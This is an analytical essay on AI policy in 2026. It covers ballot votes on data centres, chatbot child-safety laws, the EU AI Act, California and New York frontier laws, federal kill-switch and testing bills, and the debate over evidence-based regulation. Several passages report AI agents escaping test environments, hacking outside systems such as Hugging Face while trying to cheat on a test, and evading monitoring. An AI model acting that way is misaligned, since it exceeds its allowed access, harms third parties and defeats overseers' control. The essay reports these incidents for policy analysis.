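People who live near data centres, which house the computers that run AI, have had more success at the ballot box than bereaved parents have had in Congress. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict construction. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

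Some of these voters already live with the noise and fumes of a data centre. But people who vote to block a new one are acting on harm that hasn't happened yet. They don't need a victim to show them what it would be like, because they can picture the site and find out how a similar project affected another town.

Olson's argument helps explain why residents act. Suppose, with invented figures, that a resident expects a data centre to take $20,000 off the value of their house, and that in a small town their effort has a one in 500 chance of changing the result. Acting is then worth $40 to them, so they take part if the time it takes is worth $20 to them. Someone facing the same loss from a national policy has almost no chance of changing it, so the same effort would not be worthwhile. A ballot measure also lets residents decide for themselves, without persuading legislators whom the industry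 can lobby.

The results probably exaggerate the opposition, because people are most likely to petition for a vote where a project is already unpopular. The measures also don't affect how an AI model behaves. A company that loses one site can build elsewhere and train the same model there, though enough refusals could slow it down.

### Speed, margin and cost

| Harm | Result by early December 2026 | Votes |
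|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes, October 2023 | Federal law after 19 months | No objection in the Senate; 409–2 in the House |
| Chatbot deaths, from February 2024 (California) | State law after almost 20 months | Few votes against |
| Chatbot deaths, from February 2024 (Congress) | No law after 33 months | 267–117 in the House; unanimous in two Senate committees |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | Bill after 4 months, no law after almost 10 | No final vote |
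| Data centres, various dates | Local measures on 3 November 2026 | Voters against data centres in nearly every one |

Among the older reforms, the median delay was 8 months with concentrated victims and 17 months without them. Both completed AI laws took longer than 17 months, perhaps partly because the harm came as a series of separate cases rather than a single event that everyone learned of on the same day, like the *Moselle* explosion. Lawmakers may have needed several cases before they saw a pattern.

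The vote margins have more to do with what a bill would cost the industry than with how badly people were hurt. A fake nude can do lasting damage, but few people would rank it above a child's death. Yet the deepfake law passed almost unanimously with the big platforms' support, while the bill that would expose those platforms to more lawsuits has stalled. The industry's position also distinguished the older reforms that succeeded from those that failed.

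The chatbot families only partly fit Wilson's account of entrepreneurial politics. Politicians take up their cause, and almost nobody defends the danger. But a company can respond to their anger by introducing its own parental controls, then tell legislators that it has already dealt with the problem.

### Whether child victims lead to badly aimed laws

Ambrose, who works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, objects that legislators are reusing rules written for social media. Many bills require age checks, restrict content or ban minors outright. Ambrose argues that these measures inconvenience adults and cut children off from useful tools without making them much safer. Ambrose instead proposes letting parents mark a device as a child's and requiring apps to check for the mark.

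The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for free speech and privacy online, has a related complaint. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, calls the federal parental controls a one-size-fits-all mandate. Mullin also argued on Techdirt that the KIDS Act would push services to check everyone's age, because a company can't treat minors differently without knowing which users are minors. The bill doesn't explicitly require age checks, but a company worried about lawsuits might decide that asking for a driving licence is the safest option.

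The EFF objected to the deepfake law for a different reason. It warned that websites given 48 hours to act may delete lawful pictures rather than investigate, and that the law has no specific penalty for false complaints. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which represents victims of such abuse, shared that worry, although it supported making the conduct a crime. Trump joked to Congress in 2025 that he would use the law for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. Critics took the remark as an example of how a powerful person might misuse the law.

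Supporters of the bills can point out that Ambrose concedes much of their case. Ambrose accepts in the report that child suicides and shootings show a clear need for rules, and recommends that companies deal with children's suicidal conversations, which California already requires. The dispute is therefore mostly about age checks and bans. Legislators can also target their rules better without abandoning them. In Canada, Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told the committee to delay the planned ban on social media accounts for under-16s until the new commission could review companies' safety plans. Many services might then avoid the ban, and fewer people would have to prove their age. She also wanted the bill to state that those plans must cover addictive design.

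A law that only requires chatbots to refer users to help might have made no difference in two cases. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT told Adam Raine many times to seek help, and he still died. Kristie Carrier of New Brunswick, whose daughter Alice died by suicide in Montreal in July 2025, is suing OpenAI. Her suit claims that ChatGPT first directed Alice to help but later echoed her distrust of helplines. Carrier wants "hard stops" that end conversations about self-harm.

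Age limits would also miss many of the people hurt. Zane Shamblin, whose parents sued OpenAI in November 2025, was 23 when he died, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker was 18. Legislators moved by a child's death naturally write rules for children, but an adult can be just as vulnerable in a long conversation with a chatbot. The critics are right that many of these bills are poorly targeted, but the remedy may be stronger rules for everyone rather than lighter rules for children.

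### Whether the laws reach the companies' decisions

The Raines' lawsuit alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week so that it could launch before a rival product from Google. If that is true, his death was partly a failure of governance. SB 243 regulates what a chatbot does once people are using it, but has no rule on how long a company must test a model, who can delay a launch, or what its directors must know.

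This roughly fits the weaker claim about content, since the laws deal with the products that hurt the victims and mostly leave the companies' internal decisions alone. But the victims' cases influenced what the laws addressed more than the remedies they adopted. Legislators took age checks, parental controls and the duty of care from earlier campaigns about social media and adapted them when chatbots became the worry.

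A duty of care would expose more of a company's internal decisions to scrutiny than a list of product features would. To show that a company had been careless, a family's lawyers would ask what its staff had known and who had overruled them. Roll Call reports that the law professor Mary Graw Leary told a briefing that social media companies already knew from their internal documents about the harms their products contribute to. But the Senate's version applies to social media platforms, and extending it to chatbots would take another bill or an amendment.

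Canada's bill comes closer to regulating an AI company's conduct. The commission could demand information and carry out inspections, and it might examine decisions like OpenAI's about the Tumbler Ridge account. It would focus on harm to users and the public from chatbots and social media, so it would have little reason to look into a boardroom fight or a model that escaped during a private test. Those are subjects for the separate bills on frontier AI.

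Courts could go further than legislatures. Carrier has asked a San Francisco court to order independent safety audits of OpenAI, a requirement that California's legislators dropped from SB 243. A judgment would bind only OpenAI, and her allegations have not yet reached trial. Many such cases are never tried. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided what the companies should have done differently.

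## AI rules adopted or proposed before any disaster

The European Union agreed on binding rules for the most capable AI models in December 2023, before any disaster of the kind the rules aim to prevent. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product safety law, with duties that depended on what a system was for, such as sorting job applications. The proposal had no separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. In response to the popularity of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to add duties for the companies that make such models.

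France, Germany and Italy, which had AI start-ups to protect, called for codes of conduct instead of binding rules in a joint paper in November 2023. The paper appeared within days of Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, argued that the drama at OpenAI showed why Europe could not rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders. Parliament and the member states agreed on binding rules three weeks after the dismissal.

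The OpenAI board fight came up in the negotiations but probably didn't decide them. Benifei had supported binding rules for months and used the fight to argue for them, as Kingdon would expect of a policy entrepreneur. There is little sign that the fight changed the three governments' position. The Act also doesn't address what went wrong at OpenAI, since it has no rules on who may dismiss a chief executive or what a board must tell the public.

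The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how the models work and to publish a summary of the training data. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk. Its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

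A defender of the claim could point to victims behind the AI Act. The Dutch tax authority, using a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal three months before the Commission proposed the Act. Supporters of the Act often cited the scandal. It supported controls on public authorities' use of AI, but the rules for general-purpose models came later and for a different reason.

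### California's veto and the laws that followed

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a strict bill on frontier AI, in August 2024. State senator Scott Wiener had introduced it that February with the support of AI safety groups, which feared that future models could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to assess the risks and build in safeguards before release, with outside auditors checking their work. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state board to oversee developers.

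Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, told Wiener that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones, such as misinformation and deepfakes. OpenAI and many technology investors also opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 for different reasons. He agreed that California should not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them.

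Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is weak evidence that reform needs victims, because majorities in both houses had voted for the bill without any. Victims might have made the veto harder, though. The companies and investors who opposed the bill had a lot to lose and told Newsom so, while the people it would have protected could not be identified in advance and so could not campaign for it publicly.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* shaped Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, to report critical safety incidents to the state, and to protect whistleblowers. The penalty is up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, took in about that much revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter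 of 2026.

California's SB 53 and SB 243, the state's law on companion chatbots, were introduced in the same month of 2025, and Newsom signed both that autumn. Megan Garcia campaigned for SB 243 after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. Supporters of SB 53 had no victims to cite, yet Newsom signed it two weeks earlier. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, SB 53 took almost 20 months, about as long as SB 243 took from Setzer's death. Both bills also lost a requirement for outside audits before passage. In these two cases, a named victim brought neither a faster law nor a stricter one, although two bills are too few to settle the question.

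New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, were also acting on predictions of harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. She signed it that December, the month President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. From January 2027, large developers must report safety incidents to New York within 72 hours. Illinois has since passed its own law. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three states' laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

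California and New York passed their laws before any disaster, but much of the incident reporting they require still depends on harm having occurred. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that both states' definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm, such as death, injury or lost property, except when a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. The break-in at Hugging Face killed and injured nobody. If it happened again, OpenAI might have to report it to the states only if the deception rule applied. A federal draft published in June 2026 left out the actual-harm requirement.

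### What the White House did in 2026

The first federal measures of 2026 also came before the containment failures were public. In early June, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The order gives the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

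On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. The forced withdrawal was the harshest step the government took against an AI developer in 2026. It did not require a victim, and it did not require a new law because Congress had already given the Commerce Department the power.

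The White House was slower to respond to the containment failures. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). In early August Trump complained that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business". By late September he was suggesting that the Justice Department would watch it closely. On 29 September, ten weeks after the disclosure, he hosted the companies' leaders at the White House and reached an accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

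According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), the companies promised stronger internal security controls, independent safety evaluations and oversight by their boards. The accord also encouraged them to meet regularly and set standards together. Vinh Nguyen, who wrote the article and used to be the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, considered this an overlooked concession by Trump because it let the industry take the lead.

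*Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Trump created a task force on 4 October to follow up the accord. He has called the accord "morally binding". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. *Trump's AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate such incidents being reported late, but the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

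The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published the dates listed in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan 2026). By the end of the year, each company must hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

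These promises look a lot like Sarbanes–Oxley, which also relies on outside auditors, internal controls and independent directors. Clayton knows that system well from chairing the SEC. But Sarbanes–Oxley put auditors under a new regulator and made executives liable to prison for knowingly certifying false accounts, whereas the accord lets an AI company choose its own auditor and set its own standards. Nguyen expects the six companies to form a self-regulatory organisation, and warns that nobody will trust them if they alone define what safety means. American accountants also largely policed themselves until the Enron and WorldCom scandals discredited the arrangement.

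### What Congress did after the containment failures

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown if a system could cause catastrophic harm. Reuters adds that this power would cover a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. Lieu promoted the bill as an answer to a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails", so the near miss prompted the proposal.

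The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had started work on it much earlier, although its publication at almost the same time made it look like another response. It grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published on 4 June after months of negotiation. LawAI reports that Trahan decided to support that draft because of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Senator Mark Warner had also proposed, before OpenAI's disclosure, that the National Security Agency test the most powerful models, and he later cited the incident as proof that he had been right.

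The original FRONTIER Act defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). In effect, the act addressed harm to concentrated victims who did not yet exist.

Over the summer, Congress mostly asked questions. On 31 July, dozens of campaign groups and academics called for a congressional investigation (Public Citizen, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*, 2026). Three days later, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). On 10 August, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and 22 wrote to Anthropic, and they also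 called for hearings (Rozen, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, 2026).

OpenAI replied three weeks later. Greg Casar, who had led the letters, complained that the company had not released its logs or said how often its models had got onto the internet without permission (Casar, 2026). It had also neither confirmed nor denied reports that someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests. A letter from a member of Congress does not compel an answer. A committee can issue a subpoena, but Republicans controlled the committees, and all the signatories were Democrats.

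On 4 September, Irwin (2026) noted in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that the Senate was still on summer break, even though Reuters had just revealed that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German website in May. That week, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, while the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was negotiating a narrower bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. According to Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, this bill would give developers a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published the text by mid-September. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, thought a deal was still a long way off. They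 also reported that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the main House committee on the subject, now supported a kill switch.

A second wave of bills came after the November elections. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main ones on 4 December. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

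| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) |
| **Who would test models** | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| **Rules for release** | No binding federal safety standards | Models must meet government standards | Each model needs approval first |
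| **First public** | 19 November | Outline on 19 November, draft in early December | 3 December |

Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act is the strongest proposal. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

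The revised FRONTIER Act shows how far opinion moved in half a year. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and a supporter praised the July version for replacing a patchwork of state rules. The November version sets a federal minimum and lets states go further, as do the other two bills. It also treats self-improving AI as a new kind of catastrophic risk. However, the bill had lost its leading Republican, Obernolte, who had not formally joined the new version.

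None of these bills had passed either house by early December, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. They face the same 3 January deadline as the child-safety bills.

### What else could explain the activity

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the containment failures only in July, so those failures can't explain the June measures. Concern about national security explains them better. A government worried about foreign hackers and spies doesn't need injured citizens to persuade it to act, and it already has agencies and powers to counter such threats. Trahan's support for the first federal draft and Warner's choice of the National Security Agency to test models both fit this explanation.

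Security concerns also seem to get faster results. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, having admitted an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated him 11 days later. The loss was more than 15 times what Enron's investors lost, yet lawmakers were mainly concerned that restricted chips might be reaching China. On 16 November, 18 days after the story broke, the Commerce Department issued a binding rule to protect advanced chips, and members of Congress pushed for tighter export controls in the annual defence bill. The new rule dealt with foreign access to chips and did nothing for shareholders. OpenAI's chief executive also got his job back after its board fight,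 but no binding rule followed.

Elections better explain what happened in the autumn. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The revised FRONTIER Act, without its override of state laws, appeared 16 days later. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) interpret the result more cautiously in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, suggesting that AI mattered partly because it touched on the economy and on anger about a government serving the wealthy.

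The industry's campaign against regulation was also weaker than expected. Leading the Future, a political fund started with more than $100 million from technology investors, received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. By then, funds that support AI safety had become major donors. AI safety lacks organised victims to press for reform, but this money can serve the same purpose. The industry still campaigned against regulation, but it was no longer united. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote in September that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation".

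Large majorities already wanted controls on AI in June, so public opinion alone can't explain the timing. The election may have changed how many politicians thought ignoring those majorities would hurt them politically.

Warnings from inside the companies influenced what the bills cover. In July, employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research if necessary. More than 1,300 people eventually signed the statement. Rep. Whitesides's office describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have a federal agency track how far AI systems can develop their own successors, as a direct response to it. The SAFE AI Act's limits on the pace of improvement address the same concern. These provisions reflect the insiders' warnings more than the Hugging Face break-in, because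 the models in that incident were trying to cheat on a test rather than build better models.

These insiders are unusual campaigners, because Olson would expect an industry's employees to oppose rules that might cost them money. Many of the signatories owned shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. They know more than outsiders about how fast the technology is moving, so their warnings are better evidence than an ordinary citizen's and can make a catastrophe seem more probable before any accident happens. A sceptic could answer that a company's leaders may also favour rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

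Cyberattacks by people using AI do have victims, and they may have made Congress more worried about AI in general, but they do not explain why the bills concentrate on testing and controlling frontier models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and Public Citizen's letter mentioned that campaign. But the sharpest increase in attacks came too late to explain the measures of June and July. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's cyber security agency had seen a marked rise since September. Many of the attackers used cheap open models, which rules for a few leading American developers would not reach directly.

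The containment failures still made a difference. The Kill Switch Act followed within two days, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act cited the failures as a reason for their bill. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer cited recent incidents and experts' warnings. Politicians choose examples they expect to persuade, so these statements show that the sponsors thought a near miss would help their case, but not that it was their main motive.

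### Whether the claim still holds for federal law

People who think reform needs victims can point out that all this activity has produced very little law. The accord is not legally binding on companies, and Trump could drop the arrangement at any time. Export controls are legally binding, but the department that imposed them on Anthropic lifted them within three weeks. No frontier AI bill in Congress has become law. On this view, near misses and warnings can produce letters, drafts and pledges, but only a disaster could overcome organised opposition to a binding federal statute.

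The change in the Senate's timetable is the strongest evidence for this reply. Stan reports that Cruz had planned for his committee to work on an AI bill before the August recess but cancelled the session, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. He cancelled it at most a few weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and the committee used its time for a subject with dozens of bereaved families behind it. Cruz may have had other reasons, such as the lack of an agreed text, but his choice is what we would expect if the claim were true.

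It is too early to conclude much from the absence of a law. On 5 December, OpenAI's disclosure was four and a half months old. At the same point after Enron's bankruptcy, neither house had passed an accounting bill, and an observer would have concluded that Enron's victims had no effect. The median delay for earlier reforms without concentrated victims was 17 months, which would put an AI law in December 2027.

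Congress's record also does not show that it acts more readily on issues with victims. It has still not finished a law on chatbots and children, 33 months after Sewell Setzer's death. If bills fail even when there are victims, a lack of victims cannot fully explain why other bills fail.

The state and European laws are more direct evidence against the wider claim. They bind private companies, including the developers at the centre of the 2026 incidents, and legislators passed them before any catastrophe. A company based in San Francisco cannot avoid California's law, and few developers would give up the European market to escape the AI Act.

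Defenders of the claim that major reform requires concentrated victims can reasonably object that SB 53 is much weaker than Sarbanes–Oxley. It mainly makes companies publish and follow their own plans, and it has no prison terms for executives whose plans are bad. SB 1047, which was closer to Sarbanes–Oxley in strength, failed. This suggests that victims might affect how strict a law is, as WorldCom may have done for Sarbanes–Oxley. But the EU's AI Act is harder to dismiss, because it requires testing and risk reduction and carries fines large enough to matter even to the largest developers. If it counts as a major reform, the claim is false for frontier AI as well as for foreign bribery.

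The new Congress will test the remaining, narrower claim that Congress will not pass a binding law on frontier AI until many people have been hurt. Democrats will control both houses from January, but to pass an ordinary bill they will still need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. According to Lau and colleagues, some committee leaders have already lobbied against a special House panel on AI that could take work away from them.

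States may move first again. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, describe a report that Newsom commissioned and California published on 18 November. It proposes giving the state power to order emergency shutdowns, cap AI self-improvement and place independent monitors in AI companies. Those powers would go well beyond SB 53 and, in some respects, beyond SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed two years earlier. Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom, has said he will work with the legislature from January to carry out the report's recommendations.

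## Whether lawmakers should wait for a disaster, and whether one would help

California, New York and the European Union all passed AI laws before any catastrophe, and some critics think they should have waited for proof of harm. Five days before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's strict bill on frontier AI, 17 researchers published a short statement of this view, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence, because a law passed without a clear understanding of the risk may do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people could already do with older tools. For example, restricting a chatbot would not protect anyone if a would-be poisoner could get the same information from a search engine.

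The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and argues that new technologies rarely need laws of their own. In Dickinson's account, people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. The English Crown licensed printers and censored books before publication, supposedly to keep public order. In 1954 a Senate subcommittee held hearings on whether comic books caused juvenile delinquency, and worried publishers adopted a code that for decades restricted what comics could show. A psychiatrist told the senators that comics had influenced every delinquent or disturbed child in one study. But the study couldn't show that comics were the cause, because it looked only at those children, and most well-behaved American children read comics too.

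Dickinson would rely on general law instead. Courts can already punish fraud and make careless companies pay for the harm they cause, whatever technology is involved. Detailed rules go out of date, agencies are slow to revise them, and the largest companies help write them.

The harm from print and comics, which Dickinson uses as examples, was always doubtful. Steamboat boiler explosions were clearly harmful, and they kept killing people even though passengers could already sue careless owners. A lawsuit also needs a claimant who can prove a loss and a defendant who can pay for it. People who suffer diffuse harm usually can't prove their own loss, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

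Dickinson's argument does not support waiting for a disaster either. If fear produces bad laws, the months after a disaster are the worst time to write them. Romano criticizes Sarbanes–Oxley on the same grounds.

### How a demand for evidence can keep it hidden

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that lawmakers who insist on evidence before they act may prevent anyone from collecting it. AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down, because an opposing lawyer could later show the documents to a jury.

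A good safety record can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those successes were part of why engineers neglected safety warnings.

To solve this, Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing a dangerous model, limit what developers may do with AI. Process rules govern how developers go about it, for example by making them assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to pass process rules at once, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025,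 the European Union had nine of the 15 in full and five in part, while the United States had one, a government institute for AI safety.

The containment failures of 2026 support their argument. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure, and found that Claude had broken into an outside organisation's systems in April. A legislator who had asked in June for proof of such behaviour would have found little in public, although Anthropic's logs already contained it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) draw a similar lesson from the break-in at Hugging Face in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, and call for better rules on sharing information.

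Bommasani and colleagues could fairly answer that they had asked for much of this. Their statement called for more transparency, reports of actual harm and perhaps a registry of powerful models. Casper and colleagues find those proposals too vague about what regulators should do. They also object that five of the 17 researchers had company ties that the statement did not disclose. Transformer pointed out that many people calling for evidence-based policy were critics of SB 1047 who doubted that AI could be catastrophic. These are reasons to read the statement carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

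In practice the two sides hold fairly similar positions. Fei-Fei Li, one of the 17, helped lead the expert group that Newsom set up after his veto. The law that followed, SB 53, consists mostly of process rules.

Process rules have costs too. Dickinson notes that Bluesky, a small social network, stopped operating in Mississippi because it could not afford to comply with the state's age-check law. That is a good reason to exempt small companies, as the frontier AI laws largely do, but a weak reason to excuse a developer that spends billions on computing.

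### Harms too large to learn from

Reporting rules don't settle how to handle a disaster that people could not recover from. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) argues that experts can sometimes foresee an event without statistics on earlier ones. Geologists expected Mount St. Helens to erupt in 1980 even though it had been quiet for more than a century. The legal scholar Noam Kolt wants regulators to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, because ordinary risk analysis tends to dismiss dangers that seem unlikely or are hard to measure.

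Waiting for a disaster could also leave lawmakers too little time to act. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers a future in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. It warns that legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so governments that started work on them only when such systems arrived would be too late.

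A sceptic can reply that Mount St. Helens is a famous example because the prediction came true, and that people forget disasters that experts predicted but that never happened. A large enough imagined catastrophe could also justify almost any rule, including one that delayed useful medicines for years. The geologists also had evidence for their prediction, having recorded earthquakes and watched one side of the mountain bulge.

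Lawmakers who want to act before a disaster therefore need to decide what would count as a warning sign in AI. Bommasani and colleagues propose a "blueprint" that matches possible developments, such as a model gaining a specific ability, to the policies that should follow. People who disagree about whether something will happen could still agree on what to do if it does. A test result could then trigger a rule before anyone is hurt. But this works only if the legislature keeps its word and somebody outside the company sees the result, which again requires process rules.

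### A race in which a bigger catastrophe changes nothing

Some people who accept that waiting is dangerous still expect a smaller disaster to bring everyone to their senses. The finance scholar David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a mathematical model to argue that it would not. Two rivals, such as the United States and China, are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The first to deploy it wins a prize if it is safe. If it is unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe. When the winner takes the whole prize, the expected results are:

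Going first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Going second: −(1 − π)D

Here V is the value of the prize, π is the probability that the AI is safe, D is the harm a catastrophe would do to each rival, and I is the cost of deploying. The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares them. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the prize is worth $200 billion, deployment costs $10 billion and the AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. A warning disaster then convinces both rivals that a catastrophe would cost each of them $2 trillion rather than $1 trillion.

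| Expected result, in billions of dollars | Before the warning (D = 1,000) | After the warning (D = 2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Going first | −410 | −910 |
| Going second | −500 | −1,000 |
| Advantage of going first | 90 | 90 |

Both rivals expect to lose heavily but still prefer to go first. Without a competitor, a developer facing the lower cost would deploy only for a prize of more than $1,020 billion. In the race, $20 billion is enough for it to deploy. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". After the warning, the upper end rises to $2,020 billion, which widens the range of prizes for which the rivals would race against their own interests.

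The warning could even speed up the race if each rival believes its own AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and the other's only 40 per cent. By each rival's estimate, going first would then also reduce the expected harm, by $100 billion before the warning and $200 billion after it.

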